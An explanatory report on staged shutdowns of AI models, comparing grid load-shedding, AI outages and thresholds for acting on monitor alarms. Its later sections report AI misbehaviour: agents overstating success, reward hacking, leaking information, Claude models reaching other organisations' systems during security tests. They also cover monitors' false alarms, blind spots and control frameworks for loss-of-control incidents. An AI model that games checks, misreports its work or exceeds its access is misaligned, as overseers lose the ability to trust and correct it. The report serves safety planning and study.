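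A frequency disturbance spreads across the whole connected grid, while voltage problems are more local, so voltage can be dangerously high in one region and normal in the next. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. High-voltage lines that carry little current produce more reactive power than they absorb, which raises the voltage.

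Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a drop of about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse cut reactive power absorption by roughly 100 megavars. The higher voltage then tripped other plants, which had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more. Some plants were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

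| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia begins to lose step with the rest of Europe |
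| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The voltage had been rising for 79 seconds before the frequency fell sharply. Until then, Spain was connected to the rest of the continent, whose generators could share the loss. On a grid of 300 gigawatts with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing the 2,010 megawatts in the table would lower the frequency by only about 0.04 hertz a second. The shedding relays respond to frequency, so they did not operate while the cascade was building up, and by the time they did, Iberia was about to lose its connection to France.

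*Informe final sobre el apagón*, on the blog gruizlegal (2026), reproduces the final report's classification of the incident. It describes load shedding in Spain, where pumps tripped and relays then disconnected customers on local networks. In Portugal, the automatic cuts disconnected pumps, industrial consumers and customers on local networks. The panel found that the schemes in both countries met the applicable requirements, but its briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), state that they were "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature".

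Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had reached a similar view nine months earlier. It reported that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. It also said it lacked the information to judge how well shedding had worked on local networks, where most customers are. The evidence that shedding worked correctly is therefore strongest for the transmission grid, and Albustami and Taha report the panel's conclusion with the same limit.

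Whether shedding made the collapse worse is less certain. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, contrasts the 2025 collapse, in which voltage rose as load fell, with the more familiar kind, in which voltage falls as load rises and shedding load is the right response. Spain narrowly escaped a collapse of the familiar kind in December 2001. EPRI also warns that shedding tends to aggravate high voltage and can accelerate a collapse, but as a general observation, not a finding about Iberia. Endesa and Iberdrola, power companies involved in the events, paid for both pieces of work.

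Albustami and Taha go further than EPRI and list the disconnection of load and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. This is physically plausible. But shedding began only in the last few seconds, after the cascade had disconnected more than 2,000 megawatts of generation, so it can't have started the collapse and may have made little difference to the outcome.

More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. The panel's simulations, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, show Iberia falling out of sync with the rest of Europe even with significantly higher inertia. Faster voltage control might have helped. At 12:32 p.m., Spain had connected only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch them by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

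Power returned over the following 16 hours. The panel's recommendations are voluntary. It wants the reactors to switch automatically and defence plans to respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also wants grid operators, local networks and power producers to hold regular joint drills.

Adding stages to the existing scheme would not have fixed its central weakness, because every stage would have triggered only after the frequency fell. An AI shutdown scheme could have the same flaw if it responds to whatever is easiest to count. The insurer's payment agent, for example, might send no more requests than usual while paying claims twice. A limit on requests per hour would never trip, and a limit on the agent's total payout would trip only after the losses were large. A check for two payments on the same claim could catch the fault at the first duplicate.

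## Which AI uses to cut last, and what stands in for them

Grid operators exempt hospitals from rotating outages because they know roughly what happens when a hospital loses power. A developer that had to withdraw a model from most of its customers would similarly need to know how long each customer could go without the model and what they could use in the meantime.

### How much depends on a few models

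AI use is concentrated in a few products, so withdrawing any one of them would affect a large number of people at once. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, cites an estimate that ChatGPT accounts for 77% of traffic to generative AI services. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among large language models at nearly 80%.

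Some of those people use AI in skilled work. Most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) often thought about using language models while working and planned to use them more. *Generative AI and Asset Management* shows that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. FedScoop reported that US Commerce Department staff were using Claude to write analytical reports and that Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic as one of its suppliers for summarising documents.

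Past interruptions are better evidence of dependence than frequency of use, because they show what people did when the service was gone. Someone who uses a model every day might manage without it for a week.

### Italy's ban and the early ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 but remained available in neighbouring countries. Economists compared programmers' output in Italy and those countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A larger fall in Italy would probably be due to the ban, since holidays such as Easter affected all the countries.

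Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer were about 50% less likely to release software, but their release rate then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost time setting these up. But only about 2.4% of the developers released anything on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no significant fall.

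A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. They followed over 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not fall systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

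*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. It found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and that novices had gained most from ChatGPT, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to give their estimate more weight, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about novices.

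Neither group found a severe disruption, but a similar ban today would probably cause a worse one. When Italy banned ChatGPT, it was only about four months old, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and nobody had yet handed much work to agents. Investors were more pessimistic at the time. In a draft titled *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that the market reaction during the ban was about 9% worse for Italian firms with high exposure to the technology than for those with low exposure. This difference reflects investors' fears, which may not match the firms' actual losses.

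Trading volume in the United States fell significantly during shorter ChatGPT outages, according to Cheng, Lin and Zhao's *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2025). Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that the researchers found eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average, and that the fall was roughly 10% of average volume and began about 30 minutes into an outage. This delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place trades. Two hours of reduced trading may do little harm, so the study is stronger evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT than that they needed it.

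In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment on office work in South Korea. They asked ten heavy users, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long things would take. One worked overtime. Some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help, though two found human help more useful than the model's. One student, who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, would not have taken part if one had been due that week. The participants had volunteered and could quit at any time, so a real shutdown in a busy week would probably disrupt work more.

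None of these studies covers hospitals or power companies, where losing a model could be more dangerous than a late report.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI services now fail often enough for researchers to study the effects systematically. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 709 affected developers' use of AI models from 17 companies and lasted between one hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours. At least one of the 17 companies was having such an outage roughly one hour in seven.

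Wu then used the registry to test how outages affect automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records new trading programs separately from trades by existing ones, so the effect on each can be measured. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and appeared to rebound the day after that, though this could have been chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below normal.

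Programs that were already running made 99% as many arbitrage trades (trades that profit from price differences) during outages as at other times. They have to act within milliseconds, and a cloud model takes seconds to answer, so they cannot consult one before each trade. Their owners apparently used AI to write the programs but did not need it to run them.

When planning a shutdown, it helps to know whether a company uses AI to build things or to run a service. An outage of a few hours often only delays what a company is building, but a company whose agent pays claims or answers customers loses that service as soon as the model stops.

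On the morning of 3 September 2026, three leading AI services failed in the United States. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Start (UTC) | Duration | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | Just under 3 hours | An "infrastructure issue" |
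| Grok | 13:30 | Up to about 3.5 hours | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 34 minutes, with more errors later | A routing error |

A customer who switched from Claude to ChatGPT at 14:45 would have found ChatGPT failing too. Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT that day (Tiwari, 2026, *Global AI Blackout*). SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", other companies that use its machines (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). No company has confirmed a common cause.

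Wu's figures allow a rough check on whether this could have been a coincidence. The registry lists about 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic over nearly 16,000 hours. If the two companies failed independently, both would have been disrupted at the same time for about 887 × 838 ÷ 16,000 = 46 hours. SpaceXAI and five other companies together had about 575 hours, so by chance OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would all have been disrupted at once for less than two hours. The overlap expected by chance may be higher, because failures probably cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. An overlap of half an hour is therefore unusual but possible without a shared cause.

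Official records may understate the damage from such events. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) concludes that a worldwide outage in July caused no harm under its definition, which covers consequences such as injury but apparently not lost working time.

### Replacing Claude in the US government

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months. The order forced many organisations to replace the same supplier at the same time, although it was not a response to a fault.

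The simplest replacements took days. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reports that the State Department had switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by the following week. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls that model outdated, so staff probably got worse answers. The Treasury, NASA and other agencies told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to, and some uses faced being dropped rather than replaced.

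The Pentagon's task was harder. A person close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another is simple, but reconnecting everything staff have built around the old one and getting the new one through security reviews is slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

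Kahn also worried that staff who had learned over months which of Claude's answers need a second look might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. An organisation that switches models in an emergency should therefore plan for extra checking in the first weeks, when it is least likely to have staff to spare.

The six-month period was a deadline, so it doesn't show how long the work took. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft similarly advised government contractors to write a transition plan and validate the replacement models before the period ran out. In a sudden shutdown, they would have to do that work after losing the service.

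### What can stand in for a stopped model

A customer who loses a model has three main fallbacks, and each depends on preparations that somebody has to make beforehand.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version from the same developer | A version that is ready to run and works with the customer's software | The old version has the same fault, or the whole company has to stop |
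| Another supplier | A contract, working credentials, tested instructions and spare capacity | The other supplier is full, or its model has the same fault |
| Manual work | Enough people who know the job and can reach the records | The staff have left or never learned to do it |

The easiest substitute is usually an earlier version of the model. If the fault is in the model rather than the machines, the developer can run the old version on the servers the new one was using, so capacity isn't a problem. Anthropic already falls back on Opus 4.8 for individual requests that Fable 5's filter blocks.

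Switching suppliers takes minutes if the customer has prepared for it. The insurer from the earlier examples could keep an account with a second developer and send it 5% of its claims every day. Its engineers would then know that the credentials work and that the second model reads claims accurately. An insurer that opened its first account during the emergency would be competing for the developer's attention with every other customer that had lost its supplier.

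Manual work is the only fallback that needs no AI, but it is slow. If the insurer's agent pays 600 small claims a day and a clerk can pay 40, replacing the agent would take 15 clerks. If the insurer has kept five who know the job, they can pay 200 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 400 each day. The clerks would have to decide which claimants need the money most, so the insurer has to rank its own work even if nobody else does.

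### When the other suppliers are full

Most customers could switch suppliers one at a time, but not all at once. Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, each at 80% of capacity. Their capacities are then 62.5, 37.5 and 25 units, leaving 12.5, 7.5 and 5 units spare.

| Supplier that stops | Demand that has to move | Spare capacity at the other two | Demand left without service |
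|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| The middle one | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| The smallest | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the largest supplier stops, the other two can take only a quarter of its customers' work. To take all of it, they would need 100 units of capacity for the 50 units they normally serve, so half their chips would be idle on an ordinary day. Grid companies pay for such reserves to meet the N minus 1 criterion, but an AI supplier that kept half its chips idle would be at a disadvantage against a rival that did not.

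Even the 12.5 units may be optimistic, because using them would leave both remaining suppliers with no spare capacity just as thousands of programs were retrying failed requests. Capacity overload already accounts for 19% of the disruptions in Wu's registry that have a known cause, although companies' status reports rarely give one.

The remaining suppliers could make more room by pausing work that can wait. If a fifth of their 50 units were running overnight jobs, pausing those jobs would free another 10 units and bring the total to 22.5. But the customers who had ordered those jobs would lose service because of a fault at a company they had never dealt with. The suppliers would need contracts that allow this, and those customers would probably need to be paid.

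### Faults that suppliers share

Switching to a second supplier doesn't help if its model has the same fault as the first. Different companies may train their models on much of the same public text, and the same trick may get past the safeguards of several models. Anthropic, for instance, said that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, moving Fable 5's customers to those models in June would have let the customers keep working but left the supposed danger in place.

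A shared model can also lead its users into the same mistake. Xiaoxue He argues that retail investors who take advice from generative AI tend to trade alike, which adds a market-wide risk that would not exist if they made separate errors.

Suppliers may also depend on the same infrastructure. Failures at a cloud company were the most common known cause in Wu's registry, at 27%. Even a small overlap can greatly increase the time that two suppliers are down together. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year.

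A customer can check for some of this in advance by asking each supplier where its models run. Once a fault appears, engineers can send the requests that triggered it to the fallback model before moving any real work there. If the fallback makes the same mistake, the work has to be done manually or with a different kind of software.

### Ranking the uses

The fallbacks can't serve everyone, so somebody has to decide who gets them. The most useful facts about a use are how soon losing it would cause serious harm and whether it has a tested fallback. The size of the customer matters much less. For example, a rural ambulance service may send only a few dozen requests, but they are more urgent than a bank's millions of requests that can wait until Monday.

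| Order of cuts | Kind of use | Example | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Work with no near deadline | Summarising old documents overnight | Days |
| Second | Daily work that people can do themselves | Drafting an insurer's letters | Hours to days |
| Third | Essential work with no quick fallback | Paying families whose homes have flooded | Hours |
| Last | Work that protects life or helps to end the emergency | Interpreting for callers to an ambulance service | Minutes |

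A developer could not fill in such a table alone, because it often can't tell what a request is for. A nurse, a student and a novelist might ask about the highest safe dose of a painkiller in identical words. The developer also doesn't always know who is using a customer's app. Customers do know, so they would have to classify their own uses and give each class its own credentials. The developer's gateway could then sort requests by credential without reading them.

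Customers would have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is. Suppose the largest supplier in the example above stops, and 5 of its 50 units of demand are truly urgent. The 12.5 spare units elsewhere would cover them. But if customers have labelled 25 units as urgent and the gateways can't tell which labels are accurate, only half of the urgent work gets through. Exemption lists that were too long caused a similar problem in Texas in 2021.

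A quota would limit the exaggeration. If each customer could label at most 10% of its normal use as urgent, the total would stay at 5 units. Nearly all of an ambulance service's use may be urgent, so it would need an exception, which an outside body such as a health regulator could grant. Charging extra for urgent status would also discourage false claims, but a hedge fund could afford the charge more easily than a clinic. Random audits seem fairer, if customers caught cheating lose their priority.

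Priority credentials would also attract criminals, because an agent that held one would be among the last to lose access. The developer should therefore be able to revoke any single priority credential as quickly as an ordinary one.

High priority should give a hospital the first claim on a sound replacement model, rather than exempt it from the cut as it would on a power grid. A hospital on an exempt feeder still gets good electricity, but a hospital that keeps a faulty model may be worse off than one that loses it. If a model that checks drug doses starts to miss dangerous ones, the hospital should be among the first to stop using it, and pharmacists should be ready to check doses by hand until the replacement arrives.

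## Deciding when to cut: evidence, thresholds and false alarms

Whoever runs a graded shutdown has to choose a stage before knowing for certain that the danger is real. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to make this decision before they have all the information. Too narrow a cut leaves most of the harm in place, and too broad a cut can do more harm than it prevents.

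### Comparing the stages

For each stage, let c be the cost of the shutdown itself, including collateral damage, and f the share of the harm that the stage prevents. Let p be the probability that serious harm will follow if nobody acts, and L the size of that harm. The expected cost of the stage is then:

c + p × (1 − f) × L

The best stage is the one with the lowest total expected loss. Taking no action causes no disruption but prevents none of the harm, so its expected loss is p × L.

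Suppose a misbehaving model could cause a loss of $10 billion. Suspending the suspect accounts costs $1 million and prevents half of that loss. Withdrawing the model from everyone costs $60 million and prevents 95%. Closing the site costs $500 million and prevents 99%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

| Chance of harm | Do nothing | Suspend accounts | Withdraw the model | Close the site |
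|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 60.5 | 500.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 51 | 65 | 501 |
| 2% | 200 | 101 | 70 | 502 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 501 | 110 | 510 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 5,001 | 560 | 600 |

Suspending the accounts is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm, p, exceeds 0.02%. Withdrawing the model becomes better than suspending the accounts once p exceeds about 1.3%, the point where 1 + 5,000p = 60 + 500p. The developer should therefore withdraw the model from every customer even if the odds are about 75 to 1 that nothing terrible would have happened.

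Closing the site is never the best choice here, even if the harm is certain, because it costs an extra $440 million and prevents only another 4% of the loss, or $400 million. The possible loss would have to exceed $11 billion before closing the site could be worthwhile. If the loss were $100 billion, closing the site would become the best choice once the probability of harm reached 11%.

### What the formula leaves out

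Nobody knows p with much accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that companies report their models' scores on behavioural tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

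Two competent advisers might therefore give estimates of 0.5% and 5%. Withdrawing the model costs $36.5 million more than suspending accounts if the lower estimate is right, and $166 million less if the higher one is. A developer who finds the advisers equally credible should use the average, 2.75%, and withdraw the model.

The formula also includes everyone's losses, which a company might not do. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will treat the $10 billion as $1 billion and wait until the probability reaches 13% before withdrawing the model. An official who bears none of the losses from a shutdown may instead order one too readily.

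Harm can also grow while people deliberate. Suppose each hour of delay makes a tenth of the still-preventable harm unavoidable. After six hours, withdrawing the model would prevent only about 53% of the original harm (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Suspending the accounts at the start would have prevented at least as much, for one-sixtieth of the cost.

A developer can also use the stages in sequence, suspending the accounts at once, investigating for an hour or two, and withdrawing the model only if the danger proves real. Suppose that, because of the delay, withdrawal prevents 90% of the harm instead of 95%. At a 2% chance of harm, the expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × (60 + 1,000) = $22.2 million, compared with $70 million for immediate withdrawal. The saving comes from the 98 cases in 100 in which the alarm is false and customers keep the model. Above a probability of about 10.5%, immediate withdrawal is cheaper,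 because the added harm from delay outweighs the savings from false alarms.

A short investigation is this useful only if it reaches the right answer, which is hard to do in a hurry. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that in the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, the AI agents that analysed the records repeatedly omitted evidence and were overconfident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

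### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a detector checks a model's behaviour once a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days when nothing is wrong. That makes three or four false alarms a year. Withdrawing the model each time would cost about $220 million a year, while suspending accounts would cost less than $4 million.

Nearly all of this detector's alarms will be false if real emergencies are rare. If one happens once in ten years and the detector always catches it, there will be about 36 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm means a 2.7% chance of a real emergency. That exceeds the 1.3% threshold above which withdrawing the model is better than suspending accounts, but suspending the accounts and investigating first would be cheaper than either, at about $29 million per alarm. If a real emergency happens only once a century, the chance falls to 0.27%, and withdrawing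 the model on the alarm alone would be a mistake.

Tests of detectors can hide this problem if they contain as many bad cases as good ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), for example, compares ways of monitoring agents on long tasks, using 50 samples that call for an alert and 50 that don't for each benchmark. Its new method generally caught more of the bad cases and raised fewer false alarms, although some monitors still raised too many.

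Bad cases are much scarcer in ordinary work than in a test split evenly between bad and harmless sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless sessions. On the evenly split test, 90% of its alerts would be right. In 10,000 real sessions, it would catch 180 of the 200 bad ones but also flag 980 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its alerts would be right.

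False alarms are common in all the published results, though the rates vary. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of "reward hacking", where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. They also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector that is designed to detect the moment when an agent gives in to pressure to leak information. Only 24% of the actions it flagged were real leaks.

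An error rate that is tolerable for single actions can be intolerable for a whole task. That detector had a nominal false-flag rate of 5% per action. At that rate, an agent that takes 23 actions would have a 69% chance of at least one false flag if the flags were independent (1 − 0.95²³). In practice the flags clustered, and 59% of tasks had at least one. The workload may be manageable if each flag only sends one action to a reviewer, but most tasks will never finish if each flag stops the agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents* therefore recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent, set per task rather than per action.

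### How well developers detect misbehaviour

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that developers now rely mainly on AI monitors to oversee the agents they use internally, and often build those monitors from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company and check, among other things, whether the monitors cover every internal use and would catch an agent operating without permission.

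Monitors can flag misbehavior quickly. In one OpenAI case cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after detection, while people worked out what to do. Rein also notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs, though more capable systems may not.

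Searching old records is harder. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first pass over 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

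Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people more than 380 working years, so using a model was the only practical option. The result is reassuring about incidents like the four known ones, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like and the reviewing model may have shared the blind spots of the models it reviewed.

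A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Grid engineers would call this a hidden failure. As in the Ohio control room in 2003, the lack of alarms was poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

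Outside reviewers have doubted the developers' evidence even where they accept the conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models misbehaving inside an organisation from "very low" to "low" because of the security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from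 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of the previous report, about AI systems automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A METR exercise in October also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

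If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model without the monitors detecting anything new. One remedy is to set a warning threshold for capability, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August report judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, though with less confidence than before. METR's November review of the report's section on automated R&D (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had been the trigger for a shutdown plan, the two organisations would have disagreed about whether the plan was in effect.

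### Automatic and human triggers

With detectors like these, software should make the cuts that are cheap and easy to undo, and people should decide on the rest. The insurer's faulty payment agent loses $12,000 an hour, so a reviewer who takes 30 minutes to check an alarm allows $6,000 of wrong payments if the alarm is real. If pausing the agent for those 30 minutes costs $200 in staff time, pausing first is cheaper whenever more than one alarm in 30 is real, which even a mediocre detector can achieve.

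Withdrawing a model from everyone needs better evidence than most detectors can give. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple statistical detector for agents that falsely report success. When the detector flagged the most suspicious 5% of an agent's tasks, it caught 51% of the false reports, while the strongest AI judge caught 6%. When it flagged 10%, half of the flags were wrong. The study concluded that neither method was precise enough to act without human review. Flags that are wrong half the time may be good enough for pausing one agent, but few developers would want to withdraw a product several times a year on the same evidence.

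Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews an agent's work afterwards from "blocking interventions", which stop an action before it takes effect. Reviewing afterwards works if someone can reverse the damage, for example by restoring a wrongly deleted file from a backup. It comes too late if the agent has paid a fraudster who has already emptied the account, so an agent that can make payments needs a check before each one.

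Each trigger also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides. Under OpenAI's 30-minute deadline, the flagged process stops. If that deadline had applied in the case Rein cites, and the alarm had still been unresolved, the agent would have stopped about two hours sooner. For a narrow cut, stopping is the right default, because otherwise a faulty agent could run for several more hours while an engineer sleeps. For a cut that affects thousands of businesses, the better default may be to keep the service running under tighter limits and call a second person.

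### Three classes of severity

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a way to match the response to the size of the emergency. The framework covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. It treats "accidental" incidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, differently from "adversarial" ones, in which a system is working against its operators.

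| Class | What the incident merits | Response if accidental | Response if adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
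| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic collateral damage |

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents. These trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. For adversarial incidents, the paper recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

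The classes don't help much in choosing among the steps of a graded shutdown. Suspending accounts for $1 million, withdrawing a model for $60 million and closing one site for $500 million could all fall into Class 0, because none of them restricts infrastructure beyond a single data centre. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 from all customers worldwide would probably be Class 0 too. Gruetzemacher is concerned with catastrophes, however, and acknowledges that the lines between the classes are "grey". He also expects few cases in between, since an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many.

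A more basic problem is that Gruetzemacher defines each class by the restrictions an incident merits. An operator therefore has to choose a response before knowing the class, even though the class was supposed to inform that choice. The formula does yield a recommended stage, but its inputs may be little better than guesses.

Operators would also have to know early whether the incident was accidental or adversarial, because the rules for resetting are very different. An operator who mistook an adversarial incident for an accident might restore the service within minutes and let the system resume. The opposite mistake could keep thousands of customers offline for days while officials tried to verify that a nonexistent threat had ended. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and writes that the response should work even when both are poor. That is plausible for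 Class 0, where a mistaken cut does limited damage, but the paper requires "extremely high-confidence verification" before a Class 2 shutdown.

The paper is more persuasive about automatic triggers, which it argues are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage. A trigger with the 1% error rate from the earlier example would black out a country three or four times a year, and even one that erred on one day in 10,000 would cause a blackout about every 27 years. Gruetzemacher makes an exception for extreme cases in which people have lost the ability to act. The paper also recommends that any compromised circuit breaker disconnect by default, which is dangerous for a system that dispatches ambulances, though sensible for a laboratory's test agent.

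### California's precautionary power shutoffs

In autumn 2019, the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) cut power to customers across northern California before anything had gone wrong, because it feared that its equipment would start wildfires in windy weather. The shutoffs reached millions of people, and two in October lasted several days and affected dozens of counties, according to Insurance Journal (2020). ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019) reported that one was the largest planned shutoff in the state's history.

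PG&E carried out the shutoffs badly. The state regulator, the CPUC, found that across three shutoffs the company gave no advance warning to about 50,000 customers and a further 1,100 registered for medical reasons. Its website was down or unusable for most of one shutoff, its outage maps were inaccurate, and emergency agencies could not get into the portals meant to give them data. A missed warning could endanger the lives of people who depended on electric wheelchairs or dialysis machines.

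An independent office within the CPUC that represents customers asked for a fine of nearly $166 million. In 2021 an administrative law judge set the penalty at $106 million but deducted $86 million PG&E had already credited to customers' bills, leaving $20 million. The judge penalised PG&E for the way it ran the shutoffs, not for deciding to cut the power.

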